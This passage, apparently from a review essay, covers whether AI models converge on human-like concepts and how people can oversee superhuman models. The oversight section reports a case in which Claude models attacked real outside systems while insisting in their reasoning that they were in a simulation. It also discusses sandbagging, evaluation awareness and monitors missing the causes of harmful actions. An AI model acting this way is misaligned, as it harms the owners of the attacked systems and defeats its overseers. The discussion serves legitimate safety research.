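Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the trend in overall layout. The chance level of a best match over many layers can differ between models, so the correction takes more away from some than from others. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared a fixed middle or final layer, the corrected trend kept its original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether overall layouts converge.

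Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on the same distinction without any person being able to describe it. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) question why models resemble one another and human brains. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world it perceives and acts on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. Vision models learn from photographs that people took, often with categories that people chose, and these shared conditions may explain the resemblance. Bosch and colleagues suggest testing this with models that have very different senses and goals. If they are right, there is less reason to expect human concepts in a model trained only on protein sequences.

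Evidence on whether better models become more like people is mixed. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that better-performing vision models are more similar to one another and to the human visual cortex. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found on three benchmarks that networks' match with primate vision levelled off, and sometimes got worse, as they reached human or superhuman accuracy. Both findings could be true if models become more like people only until they catch up with human performance. The second finding is more relevant to superhuman models because it includes networks with superhuman accuracy, although it covers only vision.

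Mahner and colleagues provide the best evidence that people tend to understand the concepts that models converge on. Their raters could interpret nearly all of the most widely shared dimensions, and models with more of these dimensions better predicted human similarity judgements. But the study used photographs of everyday objects, and most of the models were suited to tasks that people find useful, so the result may not extend to subjects that people know little about.

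Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen as models surpass people. They cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised experts. They say the move rests on a general idea that people have yet to understand. Their prediction is reasonable, but outperforming people doesn't prove that a program has new concepts.

### Overseeing models that surpass people

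Safety tests look for behaviour that people have already named, such as deception, power seeking or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Pierucci and colleagues worry that this list is incomplete. An agent's choices might depend on an internal variable that combines how closely people are watching, which tools are available and how much of the task is left. If no word for a motive describes that combination, a monitor that looks for deception could miss the cause of a harmful action.

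However, people can recognise the effects of a cause even when they have no name for it. If an agent deletes a company's backups, anyone can recognise the damage. Pierucci and colleagues describe a real case, which Anthropic investigated in 2026. The instructions for some cybersecurity tests told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error let them reach real outside systems. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence to the contrary. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. The incident shows that people can recognise a harmful effect while its internal cause is still in doubt, though Pierucci and colleagues stress that it isn't evidence of an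 untranslatable concept.

Some effects become visible only after the damage is done, so overseers would also like a warning from inside the model. They can build one without knowing what a feature means, much as researchers reduced Whisper's errors by adjusting 100 features they had not described. Pierucci and colleagues recommend that developers identify, monitor and constrain internal structures before they fully understand them.

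A feature that helps predict harmful actions is less useful if nobody knows what it represents. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, and the feature is active before all 10 harmful ones but also before 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one in a thousand of the flagged actions would be harmful. A reviewer who knew what the feature represented might be able to dismiss most of the false alarms quickly. Without that knowledge, the reviewer would have to investigate every flagged action, and could not tell whether the feature would still be active before harmful actions in situations unlike those tested.

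Familiar names can also give overseers false confidence, because one name may cover several things. People use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's ability to recognise a test, its tendency to behave differently because of it, or the presence of an internal direction that researchers can steer. Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that these three may vary partly independently. A monitor for one might therefore miss the others.

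Training can make the problem worse by moving models away from human language. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents first learned to communicate in a human language and then trained together to succeed at a task. The agents could still use each other's messages, but the messages drifted away from ordinary usage unless the training also included constraints on grammar and meaning. Developers who want to monitor agents by reading their messages may therefore need to keep such constraints.

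Mathematical results from 2026 show that people can check some superhuman work. As Pierucci and colleagues recount, an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and outside mathematicians checked the argument. In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents exchanged millions of messages and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which every new term needs an exact definition and a program checks each step.

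People can therefore verify a result without knowing how a model found it, but this doesn't show that they could understand the concepts that guided the search. The finished proof doesn't have to include whatever led the agents to try one approach before another, and a definition can be exact without showing a mathematician why it is useful. Most of the work people might want from superhuman models also has no equivalent of Lean. No program can check whether an economic policy is wise, for example, so people approving one would depend much more on understanding the reasons behind it.
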